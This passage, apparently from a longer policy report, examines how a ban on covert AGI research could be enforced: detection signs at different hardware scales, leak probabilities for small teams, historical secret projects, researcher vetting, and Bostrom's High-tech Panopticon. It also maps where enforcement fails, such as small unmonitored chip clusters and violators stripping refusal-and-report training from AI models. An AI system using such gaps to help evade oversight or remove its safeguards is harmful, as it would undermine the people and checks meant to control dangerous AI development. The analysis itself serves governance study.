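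A lone researcher cannot copy these companies, where agents for a single top researcher can cost up to $23,000 a day. But what such a person lacks most is colleagues, and agents can fill that role by writing code, watching training runs and repairing what breaks overnight. The person still has to supply most of the original ideas and check whether a reported success is real. Agents may therefore most improve the prospects of a gifted researcher who used to need a team of engineers, while someone with no talent for research gains much less. This could change quickly. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast, and their test covers only one technique.

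Opus 5.5 is available only as a service, so its provider could in principle read what the Athanor agents were doing. But researchers have set similar tasks for models from Chinese developers that usually release their weights. In *Prime Agent* (2026), Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.3 each worked for days on reducing the number of steps needed to train a small language model. *RSI-Master* (2026) gave agents one H100 for 12 hours at a time to improve a four-billion-parameter model. Scher expects AI researchers to be considerably harder to detect than human ones, especially when they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Using AI researchers also removes one of the older signs of a secret project, which is hiring skilled staff.

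### What an enforcer can see at each scale

A covert project's machines, money and people all leave traces. The traces from its machines fade fastest as the project gets smaller. In the table, each chip is an H100, which costs about $30,000 and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling.

| Scale | Hardware cost | Power | Main signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | $3 billion | 140 megawatts | Construction, grid connection, cooling, chip deliveries, large staff |
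| 1,000 chips | $30 million | 1.4 megawatts | Chip orders, electricity supply, cooling, specialist staff |
| 16 chips | $500,000 | 22 kilowatts | Sales and payment records, unusual electricity use, talk |
| One desktop computer | A few thousand dollars | Under 1 kilowatt | Downloads, publications, talk |
| Rented chips or models | Pay as you go | None on the user's premises | Account, payments, and the work itself |

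A site with 100,000 chips uses more electricity than 100,000 American homes. MIRI's post relies on audits of chip suppliers, satellite images, analysis of power use, inspections and whistleblowers to find such sites. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a rough proposal to track AI projects the way banks track money laundering, adds company registers, customs records, building permits, job advertisements and water use. These suggested data sources came from a chatbot, but most are ordinary public records. Each is weak evidence alone, since warehouses and factories also need permits and power. The evidence is much stronger when a new company orders servers, leases a site beside a substation and advertises for data-centre engineers.

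With 1,000 chips, the project may need no new building, and satellite images may show nothing unusual. The order for $30 million of hardware is then the most useful sign, because very few companies make such chips and inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Chips sold before the ban are a bigger problem. MIRI's post gives a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, for instance because owners had hidden them beforehand. That would be enough for 10 to 500 clusters of 1,000 chips. The number of unmonitored chips should fall over the years as some break down and inspectors find others, though nobody has a good estimate of how fast.

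Sixteen chips fit in two servers. Running continuously, they use about as much electricity as 18 American homes, which stands out on a household's meter but is normal for a small business. Electricity use and the heat it produces can also mislead investigators. In 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit they thought was a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected its heat, and found about a hundred computers mining bitcoin. Scher calls the hardware in a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable", meaning he knows of no mechanism that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. An enforcer may still find some through a sales record, a bank transfer or a neighbour.

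A covert researcher using a single desktop computer is hard to tell apart from a gamer. Gamers buy tens of millions of graphics cards a year, so neither the purchase nor the electricity bill stands out. Investigators have to rely on the researcher's behaviour, which may include downloading model weights and large datasets, asking other people technical questions, or seeking credit for a discovery. Scher suggests that people who object to the ban on principle might publish their results or organise events, and that intelligence services could find them by reading public material. Researchers also tend to keep notes of their ideas and experiments, so searching their files is productive, but investigators first need a reason to search.

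A researcher's silence can also be informative, but only if they are well known enough for others to notice that they have stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it.

Someone who rents computing power needs no special hardware but is easier to detect than someone who owns a desktop. A company that rents out chips knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can often tell training from other work by the pattern of power and memory use. A company that sells access to a model can also read the customer's requests. Many AI companies already run automated classifiers on these requests to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list. He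 thinks it would be harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the monitoring covers everything, because it can't detect work on chips that nobody monitors.

A project's risk of being detected therefore depends largely on how many other people it has to deal with. A team of three that rents its chips is exposed to its supplier every day, while a larger team that owns old hardware may deal with nobody outside, so the main risk is that one of its own members gives it away.

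### How likely a team is to leak

A simple formula shows how secrecy depends on the size of a team. Let r be the chance that any one member reveals the secret in a given year, n the number of members and t the number of years. If members act independently, each keeps quiet for the whole period with probability (1 − r)ᵗ, and all of them do so with probability (1 − r)ⁿᵗ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

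P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿᵗ

At r = 1%, a team of 1,000 is practically certain to leak within five years. For a team of three the chance is about 14%, so enforcement that relied on leaks alone would miss about six such teams in seven. The chance exceeds one half once a team has 14 members. With n = 1 the formula gives 5%, but a lone worker has no colleague to report them, so this is only the chance that they give the secret away themselves, by boasting or by accident.

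The value of 1% is only an illustration. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate r from three real scandals: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic science at the FBI. For each, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the time until exposure, assumed that the chance of exposure by then was at least one half, and solved for the yearly rate per person. The results run from 0.0004% to 0.0245%, between 40 and 2,400 times lower than 1%. The table shows what these rates imply over five years.

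| Team size | r = 1% | Grimes's highest rate (0.0245%) | Grimes's lowest rate (0.0004%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 71% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 12% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 39% | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.4% | 0.006% |

At these rates, even a project with hundreds of members could often keep its secret for five years. But Grimes chose numbers that favour the conspirators, to show that huge conspiracies fail even then. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's employees. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that only hundreds or even tens of people could have known. If 30 had known, the same calculation would give 0.4% a year, not far from 1%.

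Robbins's other objections are harder to answer. The estimates rest on only three cases, all of them secrets that came out, since nobody can collect data on secrets that are still safe. That selection pushes the estimates up. None of the three cases involved a group of 10 or 20 people, so the table's figures for small teams apply a rate from large institutions to a setting where nobody has measured it.

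The original paper also mistakenly multiplied the current leak rate by the time elapsed, which is correct only while the number of conspirators stays the same. When conspirators died, the calculated chance of exposure eventually fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the multiplication with an integral that adds up the rate over the whole period, so the chance can only rise. This did not change the results for groups of constant size, such as those in the table above, but it matters for a covert team whose membership changes. Someone who leaves still knows the secret, so n should count every living person who has ever known it.

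Secrecy also doesn't have to last forever. *Do conspiracies tend to fail?* takes up the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, as long as the secret holds until the conspirators have what they want. At r = 1%, a team of three that needs only two years to build a dangerous system has about a 6% chance of leaking before it finishes.

Supporters of a ban can answer that r would be much higher for AGI than for ordinary secrets. A member who came to believe that the project might kill everyone would have a strong reason to report it, and rewards for whistleblowers would add another. At r = 10%, a team of three has a 79% chance of leaking within five years. This argument is good for teams that recruit strangers, but weaker for a few close friends who think the ban is wrong. They chose each other because they agree, and whatever keeps one of them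 quiet probably keeps the others quiet too. The argument does not apply to people who work alone.

### Four real cases

Some past cases show how secret technical projects come to light, although the well-known ones are mostly those that somebody exposed. In the early 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which had thousands of members and a great deal of money, built a plant near Mount Fuji to produce the nerve agent sarin by the ton. It also tried to make biological weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but failed despite its money and trained scientists.

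The sect gave itself away in many ways. Its front companies bought chemicals in bulk, and in July 1994 people living near the plant complained of foul fumes. Police later found residue of sarin production in the soil, which the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported on 1 January 1995. The sect had already killed seven people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, but police had at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. Police were preparing to raid the sect when its members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. A project of this size was visible, as the leak model and the list of signs would predict, but the authorities were too slow to put the evidence together and act on it.

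He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, had a much smaller team. In 2018 it used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, and a woman gave birth to twin girls with edited genes. The journalist Antonio Regalado first reported the experiment in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November 2018, after finding documents about the trial in a public Chinese register. He Jiankui had wanted to make the births public and had already recorded videos announcing them. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, but the twins had been born by the time the public heard of the experiment.

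Several scientists outside the team had known of the plan, and the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello had learned of the pregnancy in April. Some told He Jiankui they disapproved, but none made it public. The leak model should therefore not count everyone who knows as someone who might report. People may stay silent because they think it is a colleague's business, or because they do not know whom to tell. A clear law and a reporting channel might have led some of them to report. The case also supports Scher's point about publicity, since a covert researcher who wants recognition will eventually seek it, though perhaps only after succeeding.

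The anthrax letters of 2001 come closest to the case of a lone worker. Someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, and that he had acted alone. Ivins's job gave him the skills, the equipment and access to the bacteria, and his late hours in the laboratory did not lead anyone to stop him.

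The letters revealed the crime. Investigators compared genetic mutations in the powder with those in more than a thousand laboratory samples, which led them to a flask in Ivins's care. This took years, during which the FBI publicly pursued an innocent scientist, Steven Hatfill. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, and in 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council judged that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, a person with legitimate access prepared a weapon among colleagues without being caught before using it. An AI researcher who did forbidden work alongside permitted work would be in a similar position, and might leave no physical evidence to trace.

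The American government ran the Nth Country Experiment itself, so nobody had to detect the team. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired young physicists to find out whether a country without nuclear expertise could design a bomb. They had recently finished their doctorates and knew no weapons secrets. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined later. They could use only published literature. When they wanted to test part of the design, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's specialists told them what the result would have been. By 1967 they had designed a plutonium implosion bomb, the more difficult of the two basic types, and the specialists judged that it would probably have worked.

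But the physicists had no plutonium, and a country that wanted some would have had to build a reactor and an extraction plant, which intelligence agencies know how to look for. Advanced chips have so far played a similar role in AI. The comparison fails in one way that matters a great deal for a ban, because a plutonium bomb needs kilograms of plutonium however clever its design, whereas a better training method reduces the number of chips the next attempt needs.

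## Monitoring the people who have the skills

A better training method can make up for missing chips, so an enforcer has a reason to keep track of the people who might find one. How much this targeted monitoring costs and whom it can catch depend first on how many people it covers.

### Who goes on the list

Scher and colleagues estimate the number of people with relevant skills in several ways. They counted 2,708 names credited in reports on six leading models, from 168 for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. They then raised the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which publish too little for a similar count. The critical group may be far smaller. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. Up to tens of millions of people may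 have basic technical knowledge of AI, judging by how many have taken online courses or use model-sharing sites.

The table shows what each choice would mean, assuming one investigator could interview and check 50 people a year, or about one a week. It uses 500 for "hundreds" and 10 million for "tens of millions or fewer".

| Who is on the list | People | Investigators needed | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
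| Critical frontier researchers | 500 | 10 | Most AI company staff, and nearly everyone outside the companies |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 100 | Academics and independent researchers |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 1,400 | Self-taught people and scientists in other fields |
| Everyone with basic technical AI knowledge | 10 million | 200,000 | Newcomers |

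Investigators could know each person individually if the list had 500 names. Monitoring 10 million people would take about five times the staff of the FBI, so in practice software would do the checking and investigators would review only the cases it flagged. That would be close to universal monitoring. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

Monitoring a short list of researchers could still slow progress a lot. In its post on covert projects, MIRI gives a gut estimate that frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of their present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. If that is right and hardware does not improve, the time until 16 H100s are enough for a dangerous system would rise from about 7 years to about 21. The remaining progress would come from people who are not monitored.

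The short lists are also drawn from people who build very large models with hundreds of colleagues. People trusted with huge budgets aren't necessarily the ones who could find a method that works on a few chips. Scher and colleagues accept that research on alternative kinds of machine intelligence might take only a few people and ordinary hardware. Those people could be neuroscientists or self-taught programmers, who would appear only on the longest list, if at all. Chip design is easier to monitor because a small group can't build a chip factory in secret, so Scher and colleagues suggest watching the companies rather than their roughly one million employees.

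A government with something to hide might also leave names out. In December 2002 Iraq gave United Nations inspectors a list of more than 500 people from its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes (UN News, *Iraq gives UN list of scientists involved in producing weapons*, 2002). The chief inspector, Hans Blix, was not satisfied, because Iraq had supplied only about 400 names outside the nuclear programme, while earlier inspectors had interviewed or read about more than 3,500 people (Blix, *An Update on Inspection*, 2003). Iraq added about 80 names when pressed. Inspectors looking for AI researchers would have an easier start because most have put their names on public papers, but companies now publish less, and a state could train new people in secret.

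### How a name leads to an investigation

Article IX of MIRI's draft agreement divides the work between national and international bodies. Each country assigns a domestic agency to identify researchers who work near forbidden topics, tell them which research is forbidden, and penalise those who pursue it. The agency also runs a secure channel for reporting forbidden discoveries made by accident.

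An international office, the Research Controls division, checks that countries are enforcing the ban. It can arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The researcher's own government oversees the interview to prevent misconduct. The division can also track these people's employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. It reports its findings to the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, while keeping as much personal and commercial information as possible confidential.

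The version that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Article IX* on the If Anyone Builds It website, also includes researchers' "whereabouts" but does not define the word. It could mean the country where someone lives, which an annual form would establish, or the location of their phone, which would require continuous tracking.

Employment records would show if a leading researcher left a company and apparently stopped working. That might justify a phone call, but people also stop working when they are ill, have children or have made enough money, as many early employees of AI companies have. The records would show nothing unusual about a researcher who had an ordinary job and did forbidden work in the evenings.

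If someone produces credible information about a particular site, a country can request a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must agree by consensus, so either the United States or China could block it. The country being inspected then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country per year. That may be enough for suspected data centres, but it is far too few to follow up suspicions about thousands of individuals. Domestic police would handle those cases with ordinary search warrants.

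National law would set the punishment, though Scher and colleagues suggest it may need to be severe. They raise the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. Researchers would remain liable if they moved abroad. In a post on countries outside the agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team wants people who do dangerous research there to face arrest. It also wants governments to discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to such countries, arguing that even a few emigrants could greatly strengthen a foreign project.

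### Finding people who hide their work

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with organisations that have declared themselves, five with monitored chips and three with stopping the spread of dangerous models and methods. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects.

Both work best against large projects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors in the published credits for GPT-4 and 1,254 for Gemini, but a covert project might use only a small, carefully vetted group.

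**Whistleblower rewards.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would use this programme as a model. MIRI's draft adds asylum for informants and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting. Even someone who works alone may have a partner, former supervisor or hardware dealer who knows something, and the draft would protect these informants too. The American rewards come out of large corporate penalties, which a person with a few computers could not pay, so governments would have to fund the rewards themselves.

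**Intelligence gathering.** To monitor people already on the list, Scher suggests intercepting their communications, searching financial records for chip rentals and talking to people close to them. To find people who are not on it, agencies would first have to work out who is likely to try to build AGI covertly, as they have done with secret weapons programmes. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have authorised governments to watch each other's weapons with satellites and other technical means, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reads the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. Neither practice is a strong precedent for reading the private messages of people who are not suspected of anything. Interception would also probably miss a researcher who works offline.

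**Interviews.** The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the facilities they visit. Interviews are most useful when several people have to tell the same story, because investigators can compare their answers. Someone working alone has no colleagues whose answers could contradict theirs, but an interviewer might still notice that a former researcher knows too much about a problem they supposedly gave up years ago.

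People can also refuse to talk for innocent reasons. Blix's inspectors asked 11 Iraqis for private interviews in Baghdad, and all of them insisted on having an official present or meeting at the government's monitoring office. Blix thought they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities disliked. Their refusals added to the suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons, but after the invasion American-led teams found no stockpiles.

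**Polygraphs.** The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) require all their staff to take polygraph tests. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown the tests to be reliable for screening, but thinks even a weak signal could justify a closer look. He also suggests research into better lie detection. Baker and colleagues agree that a reliable lie detector would make interviews more useful, but decline to recommend developing one because it could be abused. A reliable lie detector, which nobody has, would matter most for lone researchers, because they have no colleagues who could contradict them.

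**Search warrants.** A search can find evidence that a good liar would withhold. In January 2003, inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents in an Iraqi scientist's home, many of them on enriching uranium with lasers. Iraq said staff sometimes took papers home, but Blix suspected deliberate concealment. An AI researcher might also keep notes at home.

Scher thinks the authority to search would probably have to be international, so that governments could not be lenient with their own people. One option is to give it to a judge appointed with the host country's consent. The precedent for international inspection is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, without a right of refusal. No country has used this power. Even when police have grounds to search someone's home, the whole project may be on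 an encrypted drive that they cannot read.

**Sting operations.** Police officers pose as buyers or accomplices in drug and terrorism cases, and investigators have gone undercover to catch people shopping for weapons materials. An enforcer could advertise a fake covert project and see who applied, or offer to buy unregistered chips and see who would sell. Someone who needs neither partners nor chips would never respond. But stings would make it risky for a lone researcher to recruit a second person, since any stranger might be an undercover agent. They might also draw in people who would never otherwise have broken the ban.

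### Watching the workplace

Some of Scher's other mechanisms apply to researchers who still have permission to work near the forbidden topics. MIRI's draft calls such work controlled research, which is legal but open to inspection. These measures matter because a covert researcher with a legal job in AI has better access to knowledge and chips than one without.

| Measure | Precedent | What it could reveal about one researcher | Where it fails |
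|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software on work devices | Corporate security software and classified government networks | Forbidden code or experiments on an employer's machine | Personal devices |
| Controlled workplaces without personal devices | Secure rooms for classified material | Attempts to copy files or use the employer's chips unseen | Anything done at home |
| Review of research plans before work starts | Ethics boards and approval of clinical trials | A plan that is close to forbidden work | Plans that nobody submits |
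| Review of results before publication | US controls on nuclear information and secret patents | A forbidden result offered for publication | Results kept private or posted anonymously |

Having inspectors oversee the software would have no real precedent, although employers commonly use similar tools. Scher suggests automating the analysis to protect privacy. For a whole organisation, an AI reviewer could read all the code and report only that a file contains, say, a new training algorithm, without showing the file to a foreign inspector. The reviewer would have to be competent and hard to deceive.

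Reviewing plans in advance is mainly meant to prevent accidents, but it also leaves researchers who never registered without an excuse, because they have plainly evaded the rules. Those who register honestly and still stray into forbidden work can blame the reviewers. Review can fail because people often cannot predict what research will lead to. For example, a project to make a medical model cheaper to train might produce a method that makes every model cheaper to train.

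Review before publication has a long history in the United States. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows agencies to block patent applications and forbid the inventors to discuss or use their inventions. Agencies have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography alone. But they learn of these inventions from the patent applications, and an AI researcher can use a new method without telling anybody.

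All four measures apply only in the workplace. An auditor in the next office can find out what a researcher does for an employer, but the researcher could use an idea from work just as well on a computer at home.

### Vetting schemes that already exist

Governments already monitor thousands of scientists because of what they could do, and most of those scientists accept it. The closest scheme in size is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had approval to handle them. During that year the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of them for being in the country illegally. It also carried out 196 inspections and referred 14 matters to the FBI for possible investigation.

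Before someone is approved, the FBI runs an electronic records check. It looks for legal grounds for refusal, such as a serious conviction, illegal drug use or membership of a terrorist organisation, so it cannot catch someone with a clean record and bad intentions. For the most dangerous agents, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* requires employers to look further, because a trustworthy person may change after a major life event or give in to coercion. Employers must keep reviewing these staff, and the program's rules require a procedure for people to report worrying behaviour in themselves and their colleagues.

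The case of Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, is an argument for this second layer. Ivins had no criminal record, but a panel of experts who later reviewed his records concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him out of the laboratory.

People who work with nuclear weapons face closer scrutiny. The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers those with access to weapons and certain nuclear materials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for HRP certification* requires each of them to pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year, and to take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Some also take a polygraph. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, a manager makes a recommendation based on the supervisor's and doctor's findings and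 the test results. A security specialist then reviews the file, and any doubt counts against the employee.

Both schemes have leverage that a ban on AI research would lack. They control access to a place and a material, and anyone who fails or refuses the review loses that access. Losing a job is a hardship, but the person remains free and can no longer do much harm without the pathogen or the plutonium. A former AI researcher has no post to lose and keeps all the relevant knowledge. The state could act on doubts about such a person only by restricting their liberty or keeping them away from computers.

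After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills to other countries. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, funded peaceful work for them and kept them in contact with foreign scientists. The funding gave them a reason to keep working where others could observe them. Scher and colleagues cite the center as a precedent both for monitoring employment and for using incentives alongside penalties. Under a 1992 law, the United States also offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology.

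The MIRI Technical Governance Team similarly proposes funding former AI developers to do safer research, which would also make them more expensive for a foreign project to hire. The cost would be modest if the list were short. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, less than the price of 100,000 H100s. Paying 70,000 people would cost $35 billion a year. Payments give known experts something to lose and are probably the least intrusive way to keep them away from forbidden work. But they would do little to change the mind of someone who believes the ban is wrong, and they would not reach people who have never worked in AI.

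### What a criminal law would do

Most researchers would probably stop even if nobody monitored them. Scher informally estimates that criminalisation would leave 1–10% of the present effort on frontier research, because researchers would risk prison and the contempt of their peers, and investors would withdraw. The draft agreement would also forbid anyone to fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, so a person who carried on would have few places to learn and nobody to discuss the work with. Over a decade or two, the loss of a research community might matter more than the penalties, because fewer new people would acquire the skills.

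Scher warns that the result depends on how credible enforcement is. If effort were proportional to the number of people, 1–10% would be 50 to 500 of the 5,000 company staff and 700 to 7,000 of the 70,000 conference attendees. But most of the money and computing power for frontier research belongs to a few companies, which are easy to find and have a great deal to lose. If they stopped, total effort could fall by 95% while the number of determined individuals hardly changed.

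The law would also deter lone researchers the least. Criminologists have generally found that the likelihood of being caught discourages people more than the length of the sentence, and someone working on a desktop computer has little chance of being caught. A person who expects AGI to bring enormous wealth, or to cure a dying relative, may accept the risk. People who believe superintelligence would kill everyone have the strongest reason to obey, but they are also the least likely to build it, so those who carry on will disproportionately be people who think the danger is exaggerated.

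Criminalisation therefore helps an enforcer mostly by reducing the number of people left to investigate. If only a few hundred remain active, intelligence agencies can devote far more attention to each. But the agencies still have to find out which of the tens of thousands of people on the list are still active, and whether anyone who was never on it is active too.

### When AI systems do the research

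Monitoring a list of experts makes sense only if advanced AI research takes expertise. According to Scher, most such research now needs both skilled people and computing power, but computing power alone will be enough once AI systems are good enough at the research. Someone with a capable model and enough hardware could then direct research they could not do themselves or even fully understand. AI agents in 2026 depend on people for most original ideas, so the list still has some value for now.

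Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, but not make them useless. A large project would still need managers and people to build and maintain its data centre, any of whom might talk. They also suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. A violator could remove that training, but might need help from someone who could then inform on the project. Neither safeguard would help much against one person running a downloaded model at home, who needs no data-centre staff and can alter the model alone.

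Scher's other proposals are meant to keep such models from existing or spreading. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Scher points out, however, that nobody can yet determine the most a model can do. Companies could guard the weights of more capable models, and monitored chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list. This restriction would resemble the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record, and it would not affect unmonitored chips.

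He sees one advantage in the change, which is that close monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close monitoring of people. That is true in a company's data centre, where inspectors can read what the AI does without monitoring the staff outside work. On a private computer the distinction mostly disappears, because a record of everything the AI does is also a record of what its owner asks it to do. The enforcer would also have to keep such records for every machine able to run the model, including machines owned by people who have never studied AI.

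## Monitoring everyone: Bostrom's case for preventive policing

Once anyone with a suitable computer can do dangerous AI research, watching a list of experts is no longer enough. The alternative is to monitor everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument that a civilisation might need to do this to survive. His main examples are nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and he mentions AI only in passing.

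### Inventions that nobody can take back

Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible invention or idea, and humanity cannot put a ball back once it has drawn it. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

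Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. Few colleagues would have stopped publishing if he had asked them to without saying why, and explaining would have spread the secret. If the American government had then closed every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out and told others. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery anyway.

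The government could instead have tried to remove the materials by banning glass production and seizing batteries, but pieces of glass would have lain around for years. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities after several explosions, and the authorities execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. They also pay informants, raid homes and monitor communications. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

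EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version of Bostrom's worry to a speech Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *The future of surveillance*, Garfinkel also imagines nuclear weapons made from household materials, and concludes that catching the people who planned to use them would probably take very pervasive surveillance.

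### The hypothesis and its four types of danger

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, which is more than a billion, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

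- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose the act.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

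Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
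| Type-2b | Very many people have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |
| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in good faith | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth |

The argument for monitoring individuals mainly concerns Type-1 vulnerabilities, which exist if moderate harm is extremely easy to cause or extreme harm is moderately easy to cause. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

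### Why gentler measures fall short

Bostrom considers several alternatives to surveillance and thinks each would help against some dangers, but that none would work against all of them.

Restricting information can fail because secrets leak and other people rediscover them. Censorship can also backfire. Scientists' debate over whether to publish certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

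**Restricting materials** works well for enriched uranium but fails when the ingredients are already widely available, as glass and batteries are in the thought experiment.

The threat of punishment would not deter everyone, even if capture were certain, because some members of the apocalyptic residual do not care what happens to them.

Changing people's motives achieves little if one person can destroy civilisation and the number who want to falls only from 1,000 to 500. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual, and estimates that halving it might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, so each order of magnitude for that number is about equally likely. Halving the residual reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude, the chance of devastation falls by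 about 10 percentage points, and if it covers six, by about 5.

Stopping research completely would require people everywhere to stop inventing things, and Bostrom would count permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He favours avoiding particularly dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, and speeding up protective technologies. That can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than protection. MIRI's proposed restrictions on AI research are a selective measure of this kind.

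The two remaining measures are preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing is the ability to stop any individual or small group, with extremely high reliability, from carrying out a highly illegal act. Global governance is the ability to make states cooperate when the stakes are highest. A Type-1 danger may require both, because one country that refused to monitor its citizens would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom likens such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it refuses because its constitution protects privacy.

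### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes an imaginary system, the High-tech Panopticon, to show what intensive preventive policing could look like:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The Orwellian name is deliberate.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound.
3. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
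4. When the software detects suspicious activity, it passes the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
6. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

People may take off the tag only where other sensors can replace it, as they can in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In another version, the system sends an anonymised recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation.

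A covert AI researcher could not hide from this system by encrypting files. Bostrom points out that the authorities would not need to break the encryption, because they could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens.

#### What it would cost

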